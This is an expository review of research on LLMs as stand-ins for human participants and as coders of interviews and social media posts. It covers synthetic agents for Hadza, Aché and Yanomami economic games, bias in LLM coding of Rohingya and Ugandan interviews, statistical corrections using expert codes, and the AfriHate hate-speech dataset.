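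The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. To test for it, experimenters give each person one of two items at random and ask whether they want to swap. If ownership made no difference, about half would swap, because about half would have received the item they liked less.

Most of the human results come from a project led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who also helped popularize the term WEIRD. In *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies and dictator games in three, mostly played for a day's wages or more. No society behaved purely selfishly, but average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the money. University students typically offer 40 to 45 per cent and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

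González Bonorino and colleagues described $10 as a day's wage and asked the synthetic agents to answer yes or no to each of 11 possible splits, from 0 to 100 per cent, rather than choose an amount. They repeated every question 100 times. They also ran ChatGPT without a profile as a benchmark for WEIRD populations.

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

The human figures in the table come from Henrich and colleagues. A low offer is 20 per cent or less for people and 10 to 30 per cent for agents. Including offers of 30 per cent lowers the agents' refusal rates, so the comparison slightly favours the agents.

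| Society | Average offer, people | Offer the agent approved most often | Low offers refused, people | Low offers refused, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 33% | 60% | 9 of 21 | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 60% | 1 of 10 | 54% |
| Tsimané | 37% | 60% and 70% | 0 of 5 | 68% |
| Aché | 48% | 60% | 0 of 2 | 73% |
| Orma | 44% | 60% | no low offers | 72% |
| Yanomami | no data | 50% and 60% | no data | 91% |

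The agents matched the human data best in the order of their refusal rates. Among the five societies with human data, the Hadza refused low offers most often, and so did the Hadza agent. The Machiguenga agent refused them least often, which is consistent with the Machiguenga turning down only one low offer in ten. However, of the other four agents, only the Machiguenga agent had a significantly lower rate than the Hadza agent. González Bonorino and colleagues also report a significant difference between the Hadza and Tsimané agents, but their pairwise test does not support this (p = 0.21, before correcting for multiple comparisons).

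The agents' refusal rates are far from those of real players. Tsimané and Aché players refused nothing in 121 games, while the agents simulating them refused about 70 per cent of low offers. The agents also refused very generous offers. When offered the whole $10, the Aché agent refused 31 times out of 100 and the Yanomami agent 62 times. Real Aché players showed no such pattern, though the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea did sometimes refuse generous offers. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, links those refusals to local customs under which a large gift creates an obligation.

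The agents' own offers fit the field results worst. In the field, the Aché made the highest average offers of the five peoples and the Machiguenga the lowest, but the Machiguenga agent approved an equal split most often of the five agents (56 times out of 100) and the Aché agent least often (29 times). The Machiguenga agent also approved stingy offers more often than the others, so its profile may simply have made it more likely to answer "yes".

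Without a profile, ChatGPT also favoured giving away 60 per cent and refused nearly all low offers. The profiles therefore moved the refusal rates closer to the human ones but left much of the default behaviour unchanged. That default behaviour represents WEIRD people poorly. In the dictator game, students most often give nothing, but ChatGPT rejected that option all 100 times.

### Agents that refused almost every split

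The agents approved very little in the dictator game. The table shows how often each agent said yes, alongside human results from Henrich and colleagues and, for the most common gift, from the project's earlier paper.

| Society | Average gift, people | Most common gift, people | Agent approves giving nothing (of 100) | Agent approves equal split (of 100) | All approvals (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
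| Hadza | 20% | 10% | 7 | 2 | 36 |
| Tsimané | 32% | 25% | 21 | 3 | 46 |
| Orma | 31% | 50% | 11 | 4 | 35 |
| Machiguenga | no data | no data | 20 | 4 | 44 |
| Aché | no data | no data | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Yanomami | no data | no data | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A person playing the dictator game has to choose one of the splits, so 100 rounds of the 11 questions should produce at least 100 approvals. Every agent gave fewer than 50. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. The prompt described an experimenter proposing that the agent give "at most" a certain amount, and asked whether the agent accepted. A "no" could mean that the amount was too high or too low, or that the agent objected to the proposal itself.

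González Bonorino and colleagues note that the Machiguenga and Tsimané agents were the most willing to give nothing, and see this as fitting for peoples who cooperate mainly within the family. But the Tsimané who played the real game gave more on average than the Hadza, and all of them gave something. The difference between the Tsimané and Hadza agents is the only statistically significant one that can be checked against these field data, and it is in the opposite direction to the difference between the real players.

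Human results also vary between studies, so a simulation should not have to match one exact figure. González Bonorino and colleagues cite later research in which the Tsimané gave 41 per cent on average. Their claim that the agents "qualitatively resemble" people rests on three broader patterns: behaviour is not purely selfish, it varies between societies, and economic and social conditions shape it. Almost any set of answers that changed with the profile would show the first two. The 100 answers are repetitions by one agent, so the significance tests can show that the profile affected the output, but not that it did so realistically. The resemblance is weak apart from the order of refusals.

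For the endowment effect, the researchers gave only a demonstration, using a chatbot built from Claude 3, which described pictures, and Llama 3, which wrote the replies. The Aché version listed palm pith and guava as foods it liked. In one conversation it stated a preference for palm pith, was given guava, and declined to swap, citing gratitude for the gift. A couple of conversations cannot establish an endowment effect, which requires measuring how often many people swap. The Hadza are the only one of the six peoples with a field experiment to compare against, but the published conversations are with the Aché version. The exercise better supports using such a chatbot to find items that might be worth offering in a real experiment.

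### What a profile leaves out

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that WEIRD people wrote most of their source material. The search results for the Hadza included Wikipedia, *National Geographic*, a radio story about gut bacteria and a blog post that called the Hadza lifestyle "depression-proof". The researchers suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected, or gathering new material from the communities.

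Such sources tend to describe a society's ideals. In one published answer, the Hadza agent refused an offer of $6 because receiving more than the other player would violate Hadza egalitarianism. Henrich and colleagues, by contrast, report that many Hadza hunters look for ways to avoid sharing and share mainly because they fear gossip and ostracism. This would explain why real Hadza players made low offers and often refused those they received. Henrich's fieldworkers were outsiders too, but they knew the people they described from long contact rather than from a web search.

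The profiles can also be out of date. The Aché chatbot described gathering food in the forest as the Aché's daily life. By the time of the original experiments, the Aché had lived mostly by growing manioc for much of the previous few decades, although they still went on foraging trips.

Using a single agent for each society also removes all variation within it, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. One agent cannot match the offers made in both large and small Hadza camps. Players in large camps offered 40 per cent on average and most often chose an equal split, while those in small camps offered 27 per cent on average and most often chose 20 per cent. Giving also depends on the recipient. *Preferences and constraints* describes a game in which Tsimané players were 60 per cent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group that they saw as having good access to markets. The synthetic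 agents were told only that the other player was an unnamed member of their own people.

### Results that nobody can check yet

González Bonorino and colleagues concede that the published field results may be in the training data, in which case their test shows only that an agent can repeat known findings. They argue that this would still be useful if it made the agent more representative. The agents did not reproduce the published tables, since their offers were so far from the real ones. But the Hadza's frequent refusals are a well-known finding that the model could have learned from academic texts, and it could not learn this way about a people no such texts describe.

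The Yanomami are the study's example of such a people, because the researchers knew of no earlier experiments with them. The Yanomami agent answered "yes" less often than any of the other five, both when dividing the money and when responding to offers. González Bonorino and colleagues speculate that exchange among the Yanomami creates lasting obligations, so dividing money with a stranger might seem wrong. But the agent's profile could also have been used to explain generosity, since it describes a people who value cooperation and fair distribution. A simpler possibility is that something in the profile made the model more likely to answer "no".

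Still, the result is a hypothesis that fieldwork could test. The researchers propose creating an agent for an unstudied people and recording its answers before anyone runs the games in the field. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, by Cross, Haber and Yamins, similarly recommends that agents in simulations of social behaviour reproduce known results before researchers use the agents to make new predictions.

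A fair test would also compare the LLM with a simpler method. In the original project, two rankings of the societies, one by how much people gained from working together and the other by how much they relied on markets, accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average ultimatum offers between societies. An anthropologist could rank the Yanomami on both and predict their average offer without an LLM.

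Even an accurate prediction might not show that the agent had captured Yanomami ideas of fairness. Jiménez-Buedo (2026) argues in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* that researchers have never clearly defined what these games measure, and that results from different cultures may not be comparable. She uses the Machiguenga as a test case. If people in two societies can make the same offer for different reasons, a model's offer could also match a person's without reflecting that person's reasons.

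### Outsiders' views of a group

There is experimental evidence, though from the United States, that LLMs confuse a group's own views with what others say about it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four LLMs with 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then checked which set the LLMs' answers were closer to.

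For three identities, the LLMs' answers about what it is like to have that identity in America were usually closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. The difference was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that online text rarely identifies its author's group, so when a text names a group, the writer may well be an outsider. The effect was not universal, and it disappeared when the LLMs judged whether a message was offensive.

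Flattening was more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve this, because the text became nonsensical before it was as varied in meaning as people's answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to training that rewards the most likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way.

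The four models date from 2023, and none of the groups was a small-scale society. But the proposed cause of misportrayal should apply at least as strongly to the Hadza, since outsiders wrote almost everything in their agent's profile. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black Americans, probably because the models' training data included text by authors with similar names. This partial remedy may be unavailable for the Hadza, because few Hadza authors publish online.

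### Consent and the case for simulation

The dispute over replacing participants is about more than accuracy. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace them, including three commercial products. The reasons given were speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting participants from harm (six). The case for synthetic cultural agents draws on all four reasons.

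Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome the technical faults. Their deeper objection is that replacing participants takes away their power. A person in a study can withhold information, drop out, complain, or report the researchers to the authorities. A community can turn an experimenter away, but it cannot stop someone from building an agent from web pages about it. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that researchers would simulate marginalized groups to remedy their exclusion.

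Supporters can reasonably defend simulation as a pilot, because the community can still refuse the real study, and those who agree to take part may face clearer instructions and fewer pointless questions. Wang and colleagues also accept that simulation may be justified for pilots, for studies that would otherwise cost too much, and for material that could distress participants. Agnew and colleagues concede that technical faults do not undermine the argument that simulation protects people from harm, and that low costs would most help researchers outside large corporate laboratories.

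This defence depends on the fieldwork taking place. If a simulation became the standard account of how the Yanomami share money, they would have had no part in it and no chance to correct it. They would also lose the payment, which in the original experiments was often at least a day's wages. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking communities whether they want to give up their role in research. Some might well prefer a simulation to a visit, but González Bonorino and colleagues do not report consulting any of the six societies.

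Researchers also lose a way to find out what a choice means. When the Orma played a game in which everyone could contribute to a shared fund, they named it after *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of collecting money for schools and roads. This helped explain why they gave generously. An agent can also explain its choices, but it bases the explanation on the profile the researchers supplied, so it is unlikely to reveal a custom they had missed.

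Small pilots with real people are sometimes feasible even in remote places. For *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2017) recruited 109 Tsimané and 85 Poles for a dictator game to test whether people share money differently from food or everyday objects. In communities already in contact with researchers, a few volunteers could try out the instructions and say what they found confusing.

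## Coding interviews with Rohingya refugees and Ugandan patients

Coding an interview is a more limited task for an LLM than simulating a person, because the model only has to label what someone has already said. But an LLM can still misread some groups more often than others, so even real interviews can produce false differences between people.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for this problem in 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, the district of Bangladesh where most Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live. Interviewers asked refugees and local Bangladeshis (the hosts) about their hopes for their eldest child. A typical interview had 12 or 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words each. The researchers worked with English machine translations.

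Trained sociologists read 789 of the interviews and coded each answer. Their scheme separates ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are values such as living with dignity. Ambitions include education, jobs, marriage and migration, while aspirations are either religious or secular. Other codes cover what parents can do to help, given their money, knowledge and ability, and whether they rely on God. The comparison with LLMs covers 19 of the scheme's 25 codes.

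### ChatGPT against small trained models

Ashwin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each code, the prompt gave a definition and four worked examples with the reasoning behind each label. The LLM had to interpret an answer before deciding whether the code applied. In one published example, a parent hopes that a son will memorize the Quran and teach in a madrasa, a religious school. All three models correctly labelled this as a religious aspiration.

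The alternative was iQual, which Ashwin, Rao and colleagues had developed for the same interviews and described in *A Method to Scale-Up Interpretative Qualitative Analysis*. It trains a separate small model for each code, using only answers that the sociologists have coded. It converts each answer into numbers, for example by counting its words and phrases, and learns which patterns go with the code. It tries several types of model and keeps the one that best predicts the experts' codes for answers not used in training. On a World Bank blog, the developers compare the result to a dictionary made for the specific interviews being studied.

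The researchers kept 200 coded interviews out of the training data and used them to compare the methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 96.9% | 0.542 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 90.9% | 0.414 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.4% | 0.290 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 85.1% | 0.274 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the experts'. It looks high for every method because many of the codes are rare. As with trust in Chile's political parties, a model can score well by always giving the most common answer. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

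F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers express a theme. If a model finds 20 of them but also wrongly labels 60 others, its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.36, although its accuracy is 93 per cent.

ChatGPT made about three times as many errors as iQual, and iQual had a higher F1 score than every LLM on 18 of the 19 codes. But iQual was still far from perfect. A model with precision and recall of 0.54 would miss nearly half of the real cases. Using ChatGPT to write extra training examples for iQual made no overall difference.

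The comparison favoured iQual in one respect, because iQual was trained on nearly 600 coded interviews while the LLMs were given four examples per code. It is a fair test of what a researcher should do with a large set of expert codes, but it does not show the best an LLM could have done.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

All three LLMs applied most of the codes too often. ChatGPT overcounted both religious and secular aspirations, but secular ones far more. Secular aspirations were about three times as common as religious ones in ChatGPT's coding, compared with about 1.2 times in the sociologists'. Anyone relying on ChatGPT's coding would have thought these parents' hopes were much more secular than they were.

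Overcounting does more damage when it differs between groups. Suppose that 20 per cent of refugees and 20 per cent of hosts express a theme. The model finds all of them, but also wrongly adds the theme to 15 per cent of the other refugees and 5 per cent of the other hosts. It then reports

refugees: 20% + (80% × 15%) = 32%

hosts: 20% + (80% × 5%) = 24%.

The model reports a gap of eight percentage points that does not exist. If the two groups are the same size, 92 per cent of its labels are correct, slightly above ChatGPT's accuracy in Cox's Bazar. A model that, in both groups, wrongly added the theme to 10 per cent of the cases without it would be just as accurate, but it would report 28 per cent for each group and no gap. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether a comparison between groups is reliable.

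Collecting more interviews makes the problem worse. With 100 refugees and 100 hosts, random variation would probably hide the false gap. With 1,000 of each, the gap would be about four times its standard error and statistically significant on any ordinary test.

Random errors, which are unrelated to group, do a different kind of harm because they tend to hide real relationships. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) simulated a relationship between two scores with a true slope of 0.50. When they added random errors to the first score, the estimated slope fell to 0.29.

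To look for non-random error in the coding of the Cox's Bazar interviews, Ashwin and colleagues tested whether interviewees' characteristics predicted each method's mistakes. These characteristics included refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. For iQual, they found evidence of a link in one of the 19 codes, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold. For the LLMs, they found strong evidence of a link in many codes.

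Some conclusions changed as a result. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low ambitions for their child's education significantly more often than hosts. With ChatGPT's labels, the regression coefficient turned negative and was not significant, so a researcher would have missed this difference. The coefficient for having a son as the eldest child went from negative and insignificant to positive and significant, so the researcher would also have reported that parents more often had low ambitions for sons. When Ashwin and colleagues used iQual to extend the expert coding to more interviews, they found weak evidence that parents had low ambitions for sons less often.

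They picked these examples to illustrate the danger, so the examples do not show how often an LLM overturns a finding. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimate this for a wider range of research in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies with 18 LLMs, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

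Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong. Differences in the models' coding performance accounted for only 8 per cent of the explained variation in risk, and differences in prompts for less than 1 per cent, so better prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues also found that 48 of 85 papers recommending LLMs for coding disregarded validation.

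### Why the LLMs may have misread the parents

Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the LLMs' coding reflects preconceptions from their training data, in which Rohingya families hardly appear. The inflated count of secular aspirations fits this idea. But the researchers did not run the same test on Western parents, so they cannot show that the LLMs would have coded their interviews more accurately.

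The codes may be part of the explanation. The prompt for religious aspirations listed concrete signs, such as learning Arabic or attending a madrasa. A secular aspiration, such as the hope that a child will be a good human being, is vaguer and could seem to appear in many answers, so an LLM might overuse a code like this in any country.

Translation is another possible cause. When refugees spoke Rohingya, the research team transcribed their words into Bengali before a machine translated them into English. Interviews conducted in Bengali needed only the machine translation. Refugees' answers may therefore have lost more of their meaning, which could produce more errors for refugees even if the LLM had no bias against them. Small models trained on hundreds of coded interviews could learn to allow for distortions from translation, but an LLM given four examples had little chance to.

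The prompts also contained Western examples. To explain what counts as an extraordinary effort by a parent, the researchers used examples such as saving for a science summer camp and encouraging activities that would strengthen a college application. Parents in a refugee camp may make great sacrifices that look nothing like these. The researchers could have easily tested how much the invented examples mattered by replacing them with real answers from the interviews.

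The models are now old. The journal version, by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), adds Llama 3 to its list of models and is slightly more cautious in recommending small trained models over LLMs. In 2023 the researchers suspected that the limitations would persist as LLMs improved, but there seems to be no published test of newer LLMs on these interviews.

### Correcting the results with expert codes

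Researchers can get unbiased results from a biased LLM if experts also code some of the interviews. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. It has four steps:

1. The LLM codes every interview.
2. The researchers draw a random subset for experts to code, and record each interview's chance of selection.
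3. A small model learns from this subset to predict the expert code from the LLM's code and other facts about the interview.
4. The researchers use the expert codes to correct these predictions, then run their analysis on the corrected values.

For an interview that experts have coded, the corrected value is

predicted code + (expert code − predicted code) / chance of selection.

For all other interviews, the predicted code stays as it is.

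Suppose that experts check one interview in ten, and the LLM's own label serves as the prediction. If the LLM has wrongly found a theme in a checked interview, the corrected value for that interview is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. This value makes no sense for one person, but each checked error represents about nine unchecked ones, which still have the value 1, so the ten add up to zero, as they should. In the earlier example, the correction would on average lower the refugees' figure from 32 per cent and the hosts' from 24 per cent to the true 20 per cent.

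Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of data but applies the correction later. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compare the two methods. With prediction-powered inference, researchers first run their analysis as if every LLM label were correct. They then use the expert-coded subset to estimate how much the LLM's errors distort the result, and remove that distortion. In the simple example above, both methods give the same answer.

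Design-based supervised learning works however biased the LLM is, as long as every interview has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for experts to check. Experts therefore cannot simply choose interviews that are short or easy to follow, and their codes from one refugee camp cannot reliably correct an LLM's labels for another. The chances need not be equal, so for a rare theme, experts could check half of the interviews in which the LLM found it and a twentieth of the rest.

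Free software makes both methods fairly easy to use. Fang and colleagues list packages for R and Python, which differ in the variables they can correct. Some can correct a code only when it is the outcome, as in a study of whether refugees mention religion more often than hosts. The R package for design-based supervised learning can also correct a code used as a predictor, as in a study of whether parents with religious aspirations are more likely to send a child to school.

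Ashwin and colleagues argue that since researchers need expert codes to check an LLM for bias, they might as well train small models on those codes. Egami and colleagues show that predictions from a model trained on expert codes can also be biased. In the nine tasks they report in detail, with 100 expert codes each, the average bias of such predictions was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, and the correction reduced it to 0.2 or less. Because the bias was small, iQual's results may need little correction, but a researcher who already has a random set of expert codes could apply the correction to iQual's predictions with little extra work.

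### What the correction costs

The correction takes expert time and makes the results look less certain. The table continues the example with 1,000 refugees and 1,000 hosts, where experts code 100 of each. The percentages are what each approach would produce on average.

| Data used | Refugees | Hosts | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM labels only | 32% | 24% | 8 points | 2.0 points |
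| Expert codes only | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 5.7 points |
| LLM labels corrected with expert codes | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 4.0 points |

The small standard error for the LLM labels is misleading because it does not account for their bias. With the corrected labels, an estimated gap between refugees and hosts would have to be about eight points to be statistically significant. Experts working alone would have to code about 200 interviews in each group to reach the same precision, so the LLM roughly doubles the value of their time in this example.

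The gain depends on how accurate the LLM is. In one test by Egami and colleagues, an LLM labelled 500 texts for misinformation and agreed with the experts on 78 per cent of them. Estimates of how common misinformation was had a typical error of 9.2 percentage points with the LLM's labels alone, 5.0 with 100 expert codes alone and 4.3 with the correction. In a hate speech task, the LLM agreed with the experts on only 36 per cent of texts. The correction reduced the typical error there from 3.7 points with expert codes alone to 3.6, so the LLM's labels added almost nothing but did no harm once corrected.

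More complex analyses need more expert codes. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ran regressions with four predictors and found that both correction methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes. With more, both methods usually came closer to the results of coding everything by hand than the same expert codes did alone. Design-based supervised learning did better than prediction-powered inference on average, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than the expert codes alone, for reasons the researchers could not explain. All their texts were short and in English or German, so it is unclear how well the methods would work with long interviews translated from Rohingya or Luganda.

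Baumann and colleagues also found that the corrections increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, although they brought false positives down to the intended level. For researchers mainly concerned about false positives, human codes alone often gave the best protection. With just 100 human codes, the false positive rate was about 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. But missed effects can also matter, because an aid agency that doesn't notice that refugees have lower educational ambitions than their neighbours may not investigate why.

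Both methods also rely on the expert codes being correct. Sociologists can disagree about whether a hope is religious, and outsiders among them may misread refugees more often than hosts. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses errors in expert codes. If two people, ideally including someone from the community, coded the same interviews independently, researchers could at least see how often the two disagree about each group.

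### Fistula patients in Uganda

In *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM a more open task than applying fixed codes. They used interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that commonly leaves women unable to control their urine or bowels. The women spoke for about an hour each in local languages, including Luganda and Runyankore, and the team translated the interviews into English.

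Four researchers based in the United States and two in Uganda developed a set of codes and analysed the interviews. One of them then gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o through Versa, a secure system at the University of California, San Francisco. The LLM generated its own codes in one version of the analysis and used the researchers' codes to identify broader themes in the other. It analysed each transcript separately, then merged the 17 results into one report.

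The LLM produced 39 codes and the researchers produced 54. They had 35 in common, so the LLM found about two-thirds of the researchers' codes. The researchers drew finer distinctions, particularly about the stages of recovery, and their themes were more informative. The LLM summarized the experience of fistula under headings such as "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which someone could have written without reading the interviews. The researchers' headings included wearing a diaper or padding, incontinence during sleep and self-hatred.

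The researchers took about 15 hours to devise the codes and write the analysis, compared with 2.5 hours for the LLM version. They spent another 59 hours applying their codes to passages in the transcripts, which the LLM did not do. The sixfold saving therefore applies to only about a fifth of the 74 hours that the human analysis took.

Researchers would have to spend some of the saved time checking quotations. When the LLM used its own codes, half of the excerpts it presented as direct quotations about the women's experiences did not appear in the transcripts. One supposed quotation referred to the speaker as "the respondent". With the researchers' codes, the LLM did better, but two of its 11 quotations were paraphrases and another came from a different participant. It also ended one quotation just before the woman said she had considered suicide.

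The LLM also dropped local expressions. Many women described their daily work as "digging" and carrying a "jerrycan". The researchers kept these words in their report, but the LLM wrote more generally about physical activity. Pechilis and colleagues suggest that it tended to use language that was common in its training data. This is possible, but summaries often replace specific words with general ones, and this LLM condensed the material twice. Without a comparison with interviews from American patients, the loss of local words is weak evidence of a Western bias. Invented quotations are even weaker evidence, because LLMs produce them on many subjects.

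Unlike Ashwin and colleagues, the team did not test whether errors differed between groups, and 17 interviews would be too few to do so. One version of the merged report quoted only five of the women, and the other quoted eight. If the LLM tended to leave out women with little schooling, or those whose languages were harder to translate, the study could not have detected it. A larger study could count how often each group appears in the LLM's report and check the quotations separately for each language.

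The judgement that the human analysis had more depth also needs some caution. The researcher who ran the LLM had helped code the interviews and made the first comparison, and the two reviewers knew which analysis was which. The team did not repeat the LLM's analysis to check for consistency, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. The invented quotations are stronger evidence, because anyone with the transcripts can check them.

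Privacy was one reason for choosing Versa, which does not keep the text it receives for training. The women's consent forms did not mention AI but allowed further analysis of anonymized data. Other researchers with sensitive interviews may not have access to a similarly secure system.

### Newer models and generated refugees

The most favourable results for recent LLMs come from a test on invented interviews. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, April 2026) compared 46 LLMs, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Each LLM read 150 texts in which a refugee describes needs that camp aid has not met, and chose the main need in each text from nine categories, such as food, medical treatment, physical safety and discrimination. Two experienced coders had done the same task, and a lead researcher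 settled the 5.3 per cent of cases where they disagreed.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two human coders scored 0.938 with each other. When compared with the final human codes, 32 of the 46 LLMs reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.922, and chose the same main need as the experts in 92.6 per cent of cases. Switching on a model's reasoning usually improved agreement, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.651 to 0.838.

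These scores cannot be compared directly with those from Cox's Bazar, where each LLM had to decide separately whether each of 19 codes applied, many of them rare. But they suggest that GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to what current models can do with clear categories and English text.

The remaining errors were concentrated in a few categories. Marston and colleagues looked closely at 14 of the reliable models. Nearly all had difficulty with physical safety, and most also had trouble with income and with water and sanitation. People often mention such needs indirectly, for instance by describing what happened to them without saying that they feel unsafe. No model was consistently good at recognizing needs outside the listed categories. Some of the weaker models labelled texts as education simply because the texts mentioned children.

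Six of the 14 models were weak at recognizing discrimination and tended instead to choose the service that someone had been denied. If a clinic turns a woman away because of her ethnicity, such a model might record a need for medical treatment. An agency might then send more medicine to a clinic that would still refuse to treat her. These errors can also affect some groups more than others, because a minority that faces more discrimination would have its main problem undercounted more often. Only 19 texts tested this ability. A "strong" model could make at most one mistake and a "weak" one made at least four, so the ranking of individual models is rough.

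A larger limitation is that no refugee wrote or spoke any of these texts. Claude Opus 4.6 generated them from instructions that specified the main need, other needs, the style and the complexity of the language, along with seven published quotations from refugees to guide its tone. Marston and colleagues chose this approach because refugees had not agreed to the use of their interviews for testing AI, and new interviews for that purpose would have brought them no direct benefit. But the LLMs were therefore coding synthetic responses, which may be more alike and easier to understand than those of real refugees.

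To make the task difficult, the researchers included many texts that were indirect or mostly off the point, and the human coders found the texts realistic and challenging. But every text was in English, without the errors that arise in translation from Rohingya or Luganda. The researchers also left out the most complex level of language because it produced obscure stories. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the 14 models tested, which could have given it an advantage, though it ranked only fourth on the researchers' summary score.

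Marston and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. Several of them work for the organization behind KoboToolbox, a humanitarian data collection platform that offers AI-assisted coding. However, they published results for all 46 models, including those that performed poorly, and kept the human coders out of prompt development. They describe their study as the first direct evidence on LLM coding of humanitarian data, but Ashwin and colleagues had tested LLMs on real interviews with refugees three years earlier.

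The benchmark has no real speakers, so researchers cannot compare a model's mistakes with speakers' sex, education or refugee status to test for the kind of non-random error found in Cox's Bazar. They could run that test on the 789 interviews that sociologists coded there. They could also avoid sending refugees' words to an AI company by using GPT-oss-120b, which organizations can install on their own servers. That model scored 0.876 in the benchmark, although it was one of the six that were weak at recognizing discrimination.

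## Classifying social media posts in African languages

Researchers who study hate speech or public mood can't read millions of social media posts, so they use software to label each one, for example as hateful or harmless, or as positive or negative. The posts are short but full of slang and allusion, and they often mix languages. For most African languages, there were few human-labelled posts to test the software on.

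*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents labelled tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages: Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The number of tweets per language ranges from 1,250 in Algerian Arabic to about 21,000 in Swahili.

### Who collected and labelled the tweets

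Twitter's search tool for academics supported only two of these languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. For most of the others, the team searched by keyword, hashtag, user name and location. Native speakers suggested insulting or controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers found all the tweets by hand, partly by looking at public figures who often posted hateful or abusive content.

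The usual online marketplaces for labelling work have no annotators for African languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers who knew the local culture. Three or four people labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the team used the majority label. Hateful tweets attack people for something they share, such as ethnicity, religion or politics, while abusive ones are merely insulting.

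Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some scores are probably high because annotators had already picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive. Seven of the languages, including Hausa and Zulu, had only three annotators each, so the label treated as correct is the majority view of three people.

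### What keywords and translation miss

Local knowledge mattered from the start. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. When Muhammad and colleagues searched for Hausa tweets using keywords like this one, most of the results were harmless. A platform that deleted every tweet containing the word would remove many friendly ones.

Keyword filters also miss hostile posts that contain no insulting words. One Xhosa tweet tells someone that they don't know which way the church door faces and never went to Sunday school. Annotators labelled it as religious hatred, but none of its words is likely to appear on a list of slurs.

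Translating posts into English before classifying them can remove the insult. The Zulu word *amakwerekwere* is a derogatory term for African migrants, but *AfriHate* translates it as "foreigner". *AfriHate* also translates the Yoruba insult *oloriburuku* as "unfortunate", while *AfroBench*, a collection of tests by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), translates it as "brainless". A classifier given only "unfortunate" would have little evidence that the post was abusive.

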